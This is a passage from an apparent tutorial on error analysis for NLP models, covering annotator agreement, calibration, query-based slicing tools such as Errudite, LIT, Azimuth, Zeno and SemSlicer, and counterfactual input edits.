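Social scientists who label documents have the same difficulty with codebooks. Tai and Li report that the original coders of the credit-claiming codebook described earlier reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, while independent coders who worked from the published text reached about 0.43. The original coders trained together over several rounds while refining the rules.

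Krippendorff's alpha is a measure of agreement that, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is interpreted the same way as kappa, but it also handles more than two coders and items that some coders skipped. The two analysts in the earlier sarcasm example disagreed on 25 of 100 messages. Together they used the label "sarcasm" 65 times and "other cause" 135 times. Two labels drawn at random from those 200 differ with probability 2 × 65 × 135 / (200 × 199), or 0.441, so alpha is 1 − 0.25 / 0.441 = 0.43. Kappa is also 0.43 here.

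The trained coders therefore disagreed 22% as often as chance would predict, and the outsiders 57% as often. Tai and Li suggest that the original team settled some boundaries through training and discussion and never wrote them down. This explanation would fit the contradiction they found in the codebook's rules on what Europe "must" or "should" do. A coder from the original team might remember which rule the team followed, while an outsider would have to guess. But the two groups were made up of different people, so differences in skill may account for part of the gap.

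### What reading can find

The best reason to read errors by hand is that a query can count only what somebody has already thought to look for. The analyst who searched for "thanks" got the idea from reading a sarcastic message.

In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), a language model had to mark passages in which speakers used a particular criterion to justify an evaluation. Some of its false positives were passages in which people discussed the criterion itself, for example whether it was relevant, without applying it. A committee member who asks "Should cost matter here at all?" is talking about cost but has not judged anything by it. A search for words about cost would return both this question and judgements based on cost. Every false positive in the data was either this kind of "meta-discussion" or a misreading of the definitions, and the researchers could address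 the meta-discussion errors by adding clarifications to the instructions.

Such a finding can be useful without a precise count, because one clear example is enough to show that a kind of error exists. Claims that it makes up 30% of the errors, or ranks above another kind, are less reliable because they depend on the sample and on how each kind of error is defined.

### Written rules and double coding

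Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend written guidelines that define each category and give examples, preferably including some borderline cases with the reasons for each decision. At least two people should label the same errors, or enough of them to estimate agreement. These annotators should ideally not be the people writing the analysis, so that their labels depend on the guidelines and not on conversations between colleagues. The team should run pilots and revise the guidelines until agreement passes a set threshold. Van Miltenburg and colleagues give an alpha of 0.8 as an example.

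Guidelines and expertise do not guarantee agreement. In *Neural Data-to-Text Generation Based on Small Datasets*, seven experts in language and communication labelled errors using eleven categories, with descriptions and examples for the less obvious ones. Their agreement on the 19 sentences all seven labelled was 0.45, measured by a version of kappa for several raters.

Double coding can also show which categories cause the disagreement. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026), two annotators independently labelled 300 failed answers to questions about supplied passages. Four of the six labels named the stage at which the answer seemed to go wrong. The annotators agreed on 213 answers (kappa = 0.588), and a blind review settled the rest. A program had also labelled the answers by fixed rules. The table shows how often the annotators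 and the program each used two of the labels.

| Label | Annotator A | Annotator B | Final human label | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right passages cited, but not combined correctly | 30 | 18 | 16 | 74 |
| Right passages cited, but wrong value or form of answer | 136 | 120 | 110 | 81 |

Both labels apply to answers that cite suitable passages and are still wrong, and they are hard to tell apart from the outside. The program assigns the same labels every time, but it matched the final human labels on only 154 of the 300 answers (a kappa of 0.355). Two people who apply a precise rule will get the same count, but the rule may still fail to capture what the category's name suggests. Xia therefore uses the program's labels only to describe broad patterns.

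A narrower category can avoid some of these difficulties. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, describes an analysis in which researchers checked whether a system's summaries of medical studies correctly reported the effect of the treatment. About half did not. Two readers are much more likely to agree on whether a summary reports the effect correctly than on whether it shows "faulty reasoning".

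### Calibration rounds

In a calibration round, annotators label some examples separately, discuss their disagreements, clarify the categories and then label more. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement before and after such a discussion. The study examined why language models choose a wrong word, using a method that estimates how much each part of the input pushed the model towards that word. In one case, the instructions forbade commas, but a small model gave the word "commas" too little weight and used one.

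Two annotators first recorded whether the method had revealed a reason for each failure, and at what level of detail. If it had, they classified the pattern as too little weight on relevant words, too much weight on irrelevant ones, or both. The table shows their agreement on failures from EvalPlus, a set of programming tasks, with 95% intervals.

| Decision | Before discussion | After discussion |
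|---|---|---|
| What the method revealed | 47.4% of 19 cases (27–68%) | 88.2% of 34 cases (73–95%) |
| Pattern of failure | 58.3% of 12 cases (32–81%) | 83.3% of 24 cases (64–93%) |

The first improvement is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second could be. The 19 and 34 cases add up to the study's 53 EvalPlus failures, so the annotators apparently applied what they had agreed to new cases. The figures are raw percentages, not corrected for chance agreement, which matters because one pattern, too little weight on relevant words, was by far the most common. Tan and colleagues also measured agreement before the discussion on two other sets of tasks, where it ranged from 39% to 71%, but they report no later figures for those sets.

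Calibration does not always produce this much agreement. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), five people coded the evaluation methods in 284 papers on text generation. After several rounds of feedback, they agreed 73% of the time. On a final test of five papers, the contributors' kappa with the lead authors was about 0.5 for most types of question, including yes-or-no questions.

Successful calibration shows only that the participants now agree with one another. If they do not write down their decisions, outsiders may be unable to match their agreement, as happened with the original credit-claiming coders. A stricter test is to have someone who missed the discussion label a fresh sample using the revised guidelines.

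### What papers report

Readers of published research can rarely carry out that test. Van Miltenburg and colleagues looked for error analyses in papers from three text generation conferences. Among the papers that presented a system, 0 of 16 included an error analysis in 2010, 1 of 20 in 2015 and 4 of 35 in 2020. More than half of the papers mentioned no errors in the output.

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) surveyed human annotation in NLP more broadly. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers gave the number of annotated items for 86.0% of the tasks, but mentioned annotator training for only 18.7% and released the guidelines for only 34.1%. The papers gave less detail when people were judging a model's output than when they were building a dataset. Some teams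 may have trained their annotators without mentioning it. The figure for guidelines is also less certain than most, because the people who checked a sample of papers by hand agreed less on whether guidelines were available than on plainly stated facts such as pay.

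## Interactive tools that select examples by query

Annotation guidelines leave some decisions to the person who applies them, but a query settles those decisions in advance because it is a written condition that a computer applies to every example. For instance, a person has to judge which messages belong in the category "complaints with sarcastic thanks", while a computer can run the query "the reference label is negative and the text contains 'thanks', 'thank you' or 'thx'". Anyone who runs this query on the customer-message company's 1,000 messages gets the same slice, including the messages that the classifier got right.

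The query no longer mentions sarcasm, because a simple program can't judge tone and has to search for words instead. Query tools differ in how much of an analyst's idea they can express as a condition, and in whether they save that condition when the analyst closes the program.

### The parts of Errudite's query language

Wu and colleagues designed Errudite's query language mainly for question answering. Its basic units are targets, the texts that belong to an example: the question (`q`), the passage (`c`, for context), the reference answer (`g`, for ground truth) and the answer from a model m (`p(m)`). Attribute extractors compute a property of a target, such as its length. Operators such as `>`, `==` and `and` combine these properties into a condition that is true or false for each example. For instance, `length(q) > 20` selects questions longer than 20 tokens.

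One of their examples is the question "Who created the 2005 theme for Doctor Who?" The passage credits John Debney with a 1996 arrangement and Murray Gold with the 2005 one. BiDAF, the question-answering model from the user study, answered "John Debney".

| Expression | Value | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| `length(q)` | 9 | Tokens in the question, counting the question mark |
| `ENT(g)` | PERSON | Entity type of the reference answer |
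| `f1(m)` | 0 | Word overlap between BiDAF's answer and the reference |
| `is_correct_sent(m)` | False | Whether BiDAF's answer comes from the right sentence |

Extractors can also take each other's output as input. For example, `sentence(g)` returns the sentence that contains the reference answer, so `overlap(q, sentence(g))` is the share of the question's words that also occur in that sentence.

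Length and overlap require only counting, but entity types come from a tagger, a model that labels words with properties such as their part of speech or the kind of thing they name. Taggers make mistakes, and if one labelled "Murray Gold" as a company, the question would move from the slice of person answers to the slice of organisation answers without warning. Two analysts using the same tagger would still get identical slices, with the same mistake in both.

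### The distractor query, one condition at a time

The experts hypothesised that BiDAF recognises what type of answer a question needs but often picks the wrong item of that type. Wu and colleagues turned this distractor hypothesis into a query called "is distracted". The table starts with all 10,570 validation questions, adds the query's conditions one at a time, and gives BiDAF's exact match on the questions that remain.

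| Condition added | Meaning | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | All questions | 68% |
| `ENT(g) != ""` | The reference answer is an entity, such as a name or date | 80% |
| `count(token(c, pattern=ENT(g))) > count(token(g, pattern=ENT(g)))` | The passage has more words of that type than the answer does | 79% |
| `ENT(g) == ENT(p(m))` | BiDAF's answer has the same type | 88% |
| `f1(m) == 0` | BiDAF's answer shares no word with the reference | 0% (192 questions) |

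The 192 questions in the last row, 5.7% of BiDAF's errors, seemed to support the experts' hypothesis because the conditions select exactly the questions that fit it. Any model that sometimes confuses two names would make a few such errors.

The other rows give the missing comparison. A possible distractor hardly lowers exact match, as the experts saw when they compared such groups. Requiring the right entity type removes only wrong answers, since every right answer has the right type. This raises exact match from 79% to 88%, so BiDAF must have given an answer of the right type to about 90% of the questions (0.79 / 0.88). BiDAF is therefore good at recognising the type, but it usually picks the right item as well, since the 192 confusions come from a group of at least 1,500 questions.

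The drop from 80% to 79% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares all entity questions with the subset that has a distractor. If half of the entity questions had no distractor, exact match on those would be 81%, only two points above the questions with one. If only a tenth had none, it would be 89%, ten points above. A better comparison is between questions with a distractor and questions without one, which an analyst can select by changing `>` to `==` in the second condition.

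That condition also doesn't quite match what the experts meant. It counts words, so a passage that names only Murray Gold, but names him twice, would satisfy it even though it contains no distractor. Still, because the condition is written down, another person can notice the problem.

Errudite also charts the entity types within a group. People and plain numbers made up a larger share of confusions than of entity answers overall, while organisations made up a smaller share. Users can test whether a distractor caused a particular error by using Errudite's rewrite rules to remove the distractor from the passage.

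### Queries for scoring problems and model comparisons

Queries can find errors that are not the model's fault. One question asks in what year the chemist John Mayow died, and the passage gives his dates as "1641-1679". BiDAF's software treated the two years as a single token, so it could not return "1679" alone, and the answer "1641-1679" scored zero. To find similar cases, Wu and colleagues searched for answers that contain the reference as a string of characters but have an F1 of zero:

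`STRING(g) in STRING(p(m)) and f1(m) == 0`

This returned 26 questions, or 0.8% of BiDAF's errors.

Wu and colleagues also adapted Errudite to questions about pictures, using a dataset with up to ten human answers per question. Questions with more than five different human answers accounted for 29.9% of one model's errors. They conclude that these errors should probably not count as mistakes. That goes a little too far, since a model can still answer such a question in a way no person would accept, but the finding does help identify which errors to check first.

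On the same dataset, they compared two models, one of them designed to count better. On questions that begin with "how many" and a noun, such as "How many people", accuracy rose from 38% to 49%. When an adjective followed "how many", it rose by only 3 points. The adjective group has only about 130 questions, so its accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 8 points and the true gain might be larger or smaller. The noun group is 14 times larger, so it contributes far more to the overall improvement.

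### How Errudite ranks suggested queries

Analysts who do not know what to search for can highlight some text, and Errudite suggests queries that match it. Highlighting "John" produces the patterns "proper noun", "person" and "john". Errudite ranks such patterns by a usefulness score:

usefulness = error rate / |coverage − 50%|

Coverage is the share of all examples that match the pattern. The score is higher for groups with high error rates and lower for groups that contain almost none or almost all of the examples. "Proper noun" has an error rate of 27.1% and a coverage of 35.7%, so its score is 0.271 / 0.143 = 1.90. "Person" covers only 10.3% of the examples and scores 0.56.

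The score breaks down when coverage is close to 50%, because the denominator approaches zero. A pattern that covers 49.9% of the examples and has an error rate of 1% would score 10, five times as much as "proper noun". At exactly 50%, the score is undefined. The score also penalizes very small groups only lightly. A pattern that matches a single example, which the model got wrong, would score about 2.0 and also outrank "proper noun".

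The formula also doesn't account for the model's overall error rate. BiDAF fails exact match on 32% of all questions, so a group with a 27.1% error rate is an unpromising place to look for a weakness.

### What ten users can show about a tool

After the replication task, the ten experts explored BiDAF freely while thinking aloud. Each reported at least one finding, and the average was 2.1. They then rated their findings and the parts of Errudite from 1 to 5.

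| What participants rated | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Ease of finding this, compared with existing methods | 4.9 |
| Confidence that the finding is correct | 4.0 |
| Importance of the finding | 3.7 |
| Usefulness of the query language | 4.8 |
| Usefulness of the charts of attributes | 4.3 |
| Usefulness of suggested queries | 3.6 |
| Usefulness of rewrite rules | 3.6 |

Two participants noticed that BiDAF did badly on "why" questions and, given the same options in the tool, followed their own hunches to different findings. One compared answer lengths and found that BiDAF's answers were too long, with the reference answer often only a small part of them. The other selected the "why" questions whose passage contained the word "because", expecting them to be easy, and was surprised to find only 40.

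Another participant suspected that BiDAF tends to take its answers from sentences that repeat the question's words but do not contain the correct answer. About 18% of BiDAF's errors matched a query for this pattern, which the participant took as confirmation. That figure must be compared with the share of such questions in the whole dataset.

The study shows that people who already build question-answering models can learn the language and express their own ideas in it within a 90-minute session. It is much weaker evidence that their findings were true, because the ratings record the participants' own confidence, which poorly predicted whether they agreed in the replication task. Participants also rated ease from memory, since nobody did the same task with another tool.

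### Linked views in the Language Interpretability Tool

Analysts who would rather click than write queries can use LIT, a browser program from Google Research presented in *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020). It shows the same examples in several linked panels. When the user selects examples in one panel, such as those in one cell of the confusion matrix, the other panels update to match. The metrics panel shows accuracy for the selection next to accuracy for the whole dataset. Users can also load two models and compare them side by side.

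In one demonstration, Tenney and colleagues tested how well a BERT classifier of film reviews handles negation. They searched the data table for "not" and found 56 sentences, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. A perfect score on 56 sentences is compatible with a true error rate of about 5%, and the search missed negations such as "never", so they looked more closely at one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie."

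For this they used a salience map, which colours each word by its estimated influence on the prediction. The map highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Such a map can help users choose which words to edit to test whether the classifier relies on them.

A second demonstration combined several properties in one slice. The model had to decide whom a pronoun refers to, for example the technician or the customer. Tenney and colleagues selected the sentences in which the pronoun refers to the person with the named occupation, and in which women make up less than 25% of US workers in that occupation. The model was right for 83% of the male pronouns and 37.5% of the female ones.

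LIT can also retrieve the training examples most similar to a given case. A summarisation model had wrongly written that the cricketer Alastair Cook was replaced as captain "by former captain". The word "captain" appeared 34 times and "former" 16 times in the 25 most similar training examples, so Tenney and colleagues suggested that the training data had made the model more likely to produce the phrase. That may be true, but examples retrieved for their similarity to a sentence about a captain would contain the word "captain" in any case. A better test would compare this case with similar articles that did not lead to the error.

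### Ready-made tags in Azimuth

In LIT, users decide which examples to select. *Azimuth* (Gauthier-Melançon, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool from the software company ServiceNow that starts with a list of likely problems. The tool supports only text classification and attaches "smart tags" to each example according to predefined rules. Some tags mark short sentences or sentences without a verb. Others mark examples whose most similar neighbours have a different label, which may reveal a labelling mistake or two overlapping classes.

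Other tags describe uncertainty. One marks predictions that were almost right, based on the model's confidence, and another estimates whether the model has learned enough to classify an example. A dashboard shows accuracy for each tag and class, and clicking a row opens the matching examples.

Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues tried Azimuth on a classifier that sorts requests to a digital assistant into 150 intents, such as "translate" or "weather". The classifier was 94% accurate overall, but about 10% less accurate than average on requests without a verb and about 8% less accurate on short requests than on long ones. The neighbour tags helped them find 18 wrong labels in the evaluation set and 25 in the training set. Four requests about changing an account had the label "change accent".

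Azimuth can combine these views for a single error. In one case, a request that mentioned "travel time" had the label "distance", but the model predicted "travel alert" with 41% confidence. The saliency map highlighted "travel" and "time". The most similar training examples in the "distance" class did not contain "travel", and most training examples that did contain it had the label "travel alert". This suggests adding training examples about travel time to the "distance" class.

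The tool also separates the model's own errors from the effects of later processing. Without a confidence threshold, the model assigned 5.8% of the requests to a wrong intent. When Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues rejected answers with confidence below 50%, wrong intents fell to 1.6%, but accuracy also fell, from 93.9% to 90.7%, because the system rejected some correct answers. The customer-message company might still prefer the threshold if its staff can read the rejected messages.

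### What remains when the session ends

An analyst may find a real weakness by clicking through examples and still have no record that a colleague can use. According to LIT's *UI Guide*, a user can name a selection of examples and save it as a slice. The user can also share much of the current state, including the models, datasets and selected examples, with a "Copy Link" button, and can export the data table to a spreadsheet file. The guide does not list filters or saved slices among the items the link stores.

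Suppose the company's analyst searches for "thanks", removes three messages that look sincere, and saves the other 37 as "sarcasm". A colleague who opens the link sees the same 37 messages but not why the analyst removed the other three. The colleague also cannot apply the slice to next month's messages, because it lacks the rule for choosing them that a query would record. LIT users can avoid part of the problem by writing a script, since LIT's components also run in notebooks, which combine code with its results. The 2020 version of LIT's interface handled only about 10,000 examples at once.

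Errudite users can save their attributes, groups and rewrite rules as files and reload them. According to the documentation, nearly all of the tool's functions also work in notebooks, except for automatic query completion and suggestions from highlighted text.

Azimuth keeps its datasets, models and thresholds in a configuration file, so two people with the same file and software get the same tags. Users can also mark an example with a proposed action from ServiceNow's *Proposed Actions* page, such as relabeling it, removing it or considering a new class for it. They then export the list and make the changes outside Azimuth, as the *Utterance Table* page describes. A reader can't tell the analyst's reasoning from an action such as "remove", because it covers both irrelevant examples and those that are problematic for another reason.

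In *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) tried to combine scripting and clicking more closely. They first interviewed 18 people who build or manage machine-learning systems. Ten had made their own test sets to check suspected weaknesses, usually with home-made scripts. Results were often scattered across notebooks and tools, which made it hard to tell whether a new model had lost an ability the old one had.

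In Zeno, a programmer writes short Python functions that load a model, calculate a score or compute a new property of each example. For the customer-message company, one function might count exclamation marks and another might run a tagger. Each property becomes a column with its own chart. Colleagues who do not program can then filter the columns by clicking and save the combination of filters as a slice. Because the slice is a set of conditions, they can apply it to the next model. They can set a minimum score for it and export a report as a PDF.

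Cabrera and colleagues tested Zeno in four case studies, each with one practitioner, who chose the model. One participant was auditing a model that detects breast cancer in image patches. The model was 80% accurate, and there was very little information about the images. She or he wrote dozens of functions to measure visual properties and found that the model did much worse on dense tissue. Another participant, whose model detects the direction of a voice, quickly confirmed an earlier finding that performance drops sharply at a distance of five metres. Each session lasted an hour, so the studies provide little evidence about Zeno's features for tracking models over months.

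| Tool | How users define a slice | What they can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Errudite | A query about texts, tags and predictions | Files with attributes, groups and rewrite rules |
| LIT | A selection by search, click or feature | A link to the selection and layout, or a spreadsheet file |
| Azimuth | Filters on tags, classes, confidence and words | A configuration file and a list of proposed actions |
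| Zeno | Filters on columns that Python functions compute | Functions, named filters, tests and reports |

Some later tools record more of the analyst's steps. *VibE* (2025), a tool for image models, lists every group the user has inspected, so the user can return to one and compare it with others.

### Conditions that no tagger can express

These conditions can select sarcastic complaints only if someone first labels the messages for sarcasm. This limitation affects what people choose to examine. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) looked at the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing evaluations made with Zeno. Nearly all the slices relied on existing labels, such as the language of a text, or on simple programs that measured length or matched a pattern. Of the 17 kinds of slice, only slices by topic needed machine learning.

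Keyword searches often fail even for simple topics. In a set of hotel reviews, a search for "location" found only 5.9% of the reviews about the hotel's location. Yang and colleagues then read 30% of those reviews and added phrases such as "far from" and "neighborhood", which raised recall to 65%.

Their alternative, SemSlicer, has a language model decide whether each text belongs to the slice. It works in three steps:

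1. It turns the user's criterion into a yes-or-no question, either by filling in the template "Is the text related to…?" or by having GPT-4 Turbo write one. A person or the model can then revise the question.
2. It can add eight examples from the dataset to the prompt, with answers from GPT-4 Turbo.
3. A smaller model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers the question for every text in the dataset. The texts that receive a "yes" form the slice.

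The template works better for topics than for tone. The answer to "Is the text related to sarcasm?" would be yes for the message "Your adverts are full of sarcasm", even though the customer may be sincere. The company's analyst would do better to ask whether the customer means the opposite of what they wrote.

### How accurately SemSlicer selects examples

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices that already had labels. The slices came from hotel and product reviews, online comments and a hate speech test set. F1 here measures how well SemSlicer's slice matches the labelled one.

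| Setup | Average F1 | Cost of one slice of 6,000 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Template question, no examples | 63.0% | $0.26 |
| Template question, eight examples labelled by GPT-4 Turbo | 71.6% | $1.69 |
| Question written and edited with a person's help, eight examples | 75.9% | $9.56 |

Yang and colleagues estimate that crowdworkers would have cost $432 for the same slice.

The averages combine very different scores. With the template question and eight examples, F1 was 97.0% for book reviews but 29.8% for comments that refer to men. Only about 150 of the 6,000 comments belonged to the latter slice. A model that wrongly includes just 5% of the other 5,850 adds almost 300 comments, about twice as many as the slice should contain.

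Some of SemSlicer's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. Yang and colleagues read 40 texts that SemSlicer had included in a slice despite their labels, and judged that 24 of them did belong. Some comments that mentioned "church" or "scripture", for example, lacked the label "Christian". The researchers did not check the texts that SemSlicer appeared to have missed.

An imperfect slice can still reveal a model's weakness. Yang and colleagues tested whether a classifier did significantly worse on each labelled slice than on the whole dataset, and found that it did on seven. SemSlicer's versions of the slices led to the same conclusion for all seven, with one false alarm among the other 19.

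The estimated size of a weakness is less reliable. The classifier's accuracy was 93.5% overall, but 82.8% on comments labelled as referring to gay people and 87.8% on the comments SemSlicer selected for that slice. Wrongly included comments probably move the slice's accuracy closer to the average.

A more serious problem arises if the slicing model and the classifier make errors on the same texts. Suppose both recognise obvious sarcasm but miss the subtle kind. The slice will then contain only obvious sarcasm, which the classifier handles well, and the analyst will conclude that sarcasm does not cause errors. The 26 slices do not show how likely this is, because they are all defined by what a text is about or whom it mentions, and tone may be harder to judge.

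### Exact and semantic conditions

An exact query selects the same examples each time, provided that the data and any tagger stay the same. But it captures only what a program can count or match, and if it uses a tagger, the tagger's errors affect which examples are selected. A semantic condition can come closer to what the analyst means, but the slice then depends on a particular model and prompt.

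The wording of the prompt can matter a great deal. For texts about immigrants in the hate-speech test set, F1 was 80.0% with the template question, 21.9% with GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the template, and 94.5% with a question GPT-4 Turbo wrote itself. The same model labelled the texts each time, without any examples in the prompt.

The same procedure can produce different questions from one run to the next. When Yang and colleagues repeated it five times on seven slices, the F1 for a single slice varied by up to 14 points. Fixing the question removes most of this variation, because the labelling model is set to give the same answer to the same prompt. A reproducible record of a semantic slice therefore has to include the final prompt and the exact model, and it is safer to store the list of selected examples as well.

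Seeing the selected texts may also change the analyst's idea of what to look for, much as a calibration round helps annotators clarify a definition. In a case study with only one participant, a researcher asked SemSlicer for texts related to gender and received many that merely contained words like "she". On seeing these, the researcher realised that the texts of interest were about imbalances of power, and agreed with most of the selection after a second run.

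Yang and colleagues' figures date from 2024, and newer models may select examples more accurately. GPT-5 did well at picking out evaluative uses of "consider", but that condition is well defined. For a vaguer one such as sarcasm, an analyst would still need to label a sample by hand, including some messages the model left out of the slice, and compare those labels with the model's selections.

### Slices from human labels since 2024

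People can also handle such conditions by labelling a few examples and letting an algorithm infer the remaining labels. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on errors in detecting toxic comments. The algorithm chose which errors to show an annotator, who judged whether they belonged to the same slice. Choosing the errors it was least certain about worked best. On several slices, this strategy reached competitive accuracy with only 2–10% of the available labels.

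*Divisi* (2025) still uses exact rules, helping users explore groups defined by simple conditions, such as the presence of "try" or "trying". The paper applies the tool to prompts that may lead language models to give unsafe answers. Many of the groups with the most consistently unsafe answers concerned specific crimes, such as money laundering, but the chosen rules did not explain many other regions of the data. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) extends interactive slicing to leaderboards, so users can rank many models on the kinds of examples that matter to them.

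When an evaluation set is small, people can label every example once. In *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?*, Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues (2025) compared models that turn written requests into automated office workflows. They read the errors of the model then in production, identified 24 features of requests that seemed to cause trouble, and recorded which of these each of 108 requests had. They could then calculate any new model's score on each feature without reading its answers.

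On the 22 requests that needed a loop, the researchers' fine-tuned model scored 64.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.7. On the 37 requests with conditions for starting the workflow, the fine-tuned model scored 70.0 and Gemini 60.4. Some other slices contained only five requests, too few to conclude much. The chosen features also tend to expose the production model's weaknesses, so the table might have no column for a kind of request that Gemini failed on but the production model handled well.

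## Editing inputs to test a suspected cause

A query can show that a property and an error occur together, but not that one causes the other. For the 192 questions that the distractor query selected, BiDAF picked a wrong name, date or number of the right type. The presence of that item may have caused the error, but BiDAF may also have matched the question to the wrong sentence and returned whatever name it found there.

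A counterfactual edit can help distinguish between these explanations. The analyst removes or adds the suspected cause and checks whether the prediction changes. If the distractor caused the error, BiDAF should answer correctly once the distractor is removed.

### Rewrite rules

Errudite users can edit one example by hand or write a rule that edits every example in a group. A rule has the form `rewrite(target, from → to)`, where the target is the part of the example to change. It works like search and replace, except that words in capitals stand for a type of word. Wu and colleagues give this example:

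`rewrite(q, "who VERB" → "what person VERB")`

The rule turns "Who created the 2005 theme" into "What person created the 2005 theme". Users can also make this change by hand in one question, and Errudite then suggests up to five rules that generalise it. Errudite tests candidate rules on 100 random examples and gives priority to rules that apply to many examples and don't duplicate other rules. It penalises very general rules, such as one that changes every noun to "what person".

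One participant in the user study noticed that BiDAF gave overly long answers to "why" questions and tried a rule that rewrote them as "what" questions. Of the 151 questions rewritten, 46 got shorter answers and 6 got longer ones, but F1 rose for only 19. The wording of the question therefore affects the length of some answers but explains few of the errors.

### Removing the distractor from 192 passages

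To test the distractor hypothesis, Wu and colleagues replaced BiDAF's wrong answer in the passage with a meaningless symbol:

`rewrite(c, STRING(p(m)) → "#")`

In the Doctor Who passage, "John Debney created a new arrangement" becomes "# created a new arrangement". BiDAF then answered all 192 questions again.

| BiDAF's new answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 91 (47%) |
| A different wrong answer | 56 (29%) |
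| The same place in the passage, now "#" | 45 (23%) |

In the 91 corrected cases, BiDAF made the error only when the deleted words were present, but the fact that those words were of the right type may not be the reason. The rule deletes BiDAF's own answer, so the model has to give another, which will sometimes be right whatever caused the first error. To check whether the type matters, an analyst could apply the same rule to errors in which BiDAF's answer had the wrong type. If about 47% of those also became correct, the shared type would not explain the corrections.

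In the 56 cases with a different wrong answer, the new answer was almost always another item of the same type. This fits the hypothesis, because a passage with four dates contains three distractors and the rule removes only one. It also fits a model that cannot match the question to the right date. Even that model would answer correctly if all three distractors were deleted, because only the right date would remain, so a correct answer would not show that it can use the question to choose a date.

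The 45 unchanged cases count against the hypothesis, since BiDAF predicted the same location even without a name or number there. The surrounding words may have led to this prediction. For instance, a model that matches words from the question could still match "created" right after the "#".

Wu and colleagues conclude that distractors confuse BiDAF when it gets such a question wrong. The 91 corrections support this, but the test covered only wrong answers, so it could not show whether an edit would also make a correct answer wrong. A fuller test would also add distractors to passages where BiDAF had answered correctly.

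### When the obvious explanation mostly fails

The tokenisation problem described earlier, in which BiDAF's software read "1641-1679" as one token, seems to need no test. Wu and colleagues nevertheless wrote a rule that puts spaces around the dash:

`rewrite(sentence(g), "-" → " - ")`

The rule changed 13 of the 26 questions that their query had found. Some of the others had a different formatting fault, such as a "citation needed" tag attached to a year. BiDAF now answered 4 of the 13 correctly. For 5 it still returned the whole range of years, and for the other 4 it returned a different wrong answer, which was one token long and so presumably the other year.

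The tokenisation had made a correct answer impossible in all 13 cases, but fixing it corrected only four. The other nine errors had a second cause, which the first had hidden. An edit that fails to repair an error therefore shows that removing the suspected cause is not enough, but does not rule that cause out.

### Conditions for a valid edit

A counterfactual edit is good evidence about a cause only under three conditions:

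1. The edit changes the suspected factor and nothing else that could affect the prediction.
2. The edited text is still the kind of text the model normally handles.
3. The analyst knows the correct answer for the edited text.

A few participants in the Errudite study worried about the first condition, fearing that edits might have unintended side effects. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewritten texts to study language models as graders, distinguishes two such effects. A rewrite may accidentally change either the content that should determine the answer or some other feature that was meant to stay the same.

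The customer-message example has this problem. Changing "Thanks for losing my order again" to "You lost my order again" removes both the word "thanks" and the sarcasm. If the prediction changes to "negative", the analyst still can't tell which of them caused the error. "Great job losing my order again" is a better edit because it removes the word but keeps the sarcasm. If the classifier still predicts "positive", the word "thanks" alone cannot explain the error.

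Automatic rules easily break the second condition. Taken literally, the rule for "why" questions replaces "Why" and the next verb with "What is the reason that", so "Why is Priestley usually given credit" becomes the ungrammatical "What is the reason that Priestley usually given credit". Some of BiDAF's answers may have changed because of the broken grammar.

Placeholders such as "#" cause similar trouble, because a model's training data may never have contained one where a name should be. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared five ways of removing random words from a text. Replacing the words' internal representations with zeros left BERT's accuracy on film reviews up to 10.45 points lower than replacing the words with BERT's own mask symbol, which was used in its training. The method of removal can therefore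 affect accuracy substantially, whichever words the analyst removes.

A placeholder can also give the model information. *AbsenceBench* (2025) asks language models to identify text deleted from a document. When the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap, performance rose by 41.9% on average.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reviews remedies for this bias. Filling gaps in a text with realistic words can introduce new artefacts. Training the model on texts with gaps works well, but it is expensive, and it is impossible if the model is available only through a company's interface. It also produces a different model from the one whose errors the analyst wanted to explain.

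The third condition fails when the edit changes the right answer. If the question were "Who arranged the theme after John Debney?", replacing "John Debney" in the passage with "#" would make the question unanswerable. The analyst would then score BiDAF against a reference answer that the passage no longer supports.

### An equally large edit elsewhere

An edit that changes only the suspected cause still needs a control, because models sometimes change their answers after any change to the input. The analyst should also make an equally large edit elsewhere in the same text that should not affect the answer, and compare the results.

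In an invented example, a classifier fails to label 30 complaints containing "thanks" as "negative". The analyst deletes "thanks" from each one, repairing the grammar where necessary, and 12 predictions change to "negative". That looks like good evidence that the word contributed to those errors. To check whether deleting any word would have the same effect, the analyst then restores "thanks" and deletes a different, unimportant word from each message.

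| | Other word deleted: changes to negative | Other word deleted: no change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks" deleted: changes to negative | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| "Thanks" deleted: no change | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 9 | 21 | 30 |

Deleting an unimportant word, the control, repairs 9 errors, so "thanks" accounts for at most 3 more, or 10% of the messages. Only the nine messages on which the two deletions had different effects help to compare them. Deleting "thanks" repaired six of these and the control repaired three. If both deletions were equally effective, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. If the control had repaired only 2 errors and the split had been 11 to 1, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

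The analyst can also run the test in reverse by adding "thanks" to the 30 complaints that the classifier caught without it. If the word pushes predictions towards "positive", the classifier should now misclassify some of these complaints, and more than it does after a neutral word such as "today" is added instead.

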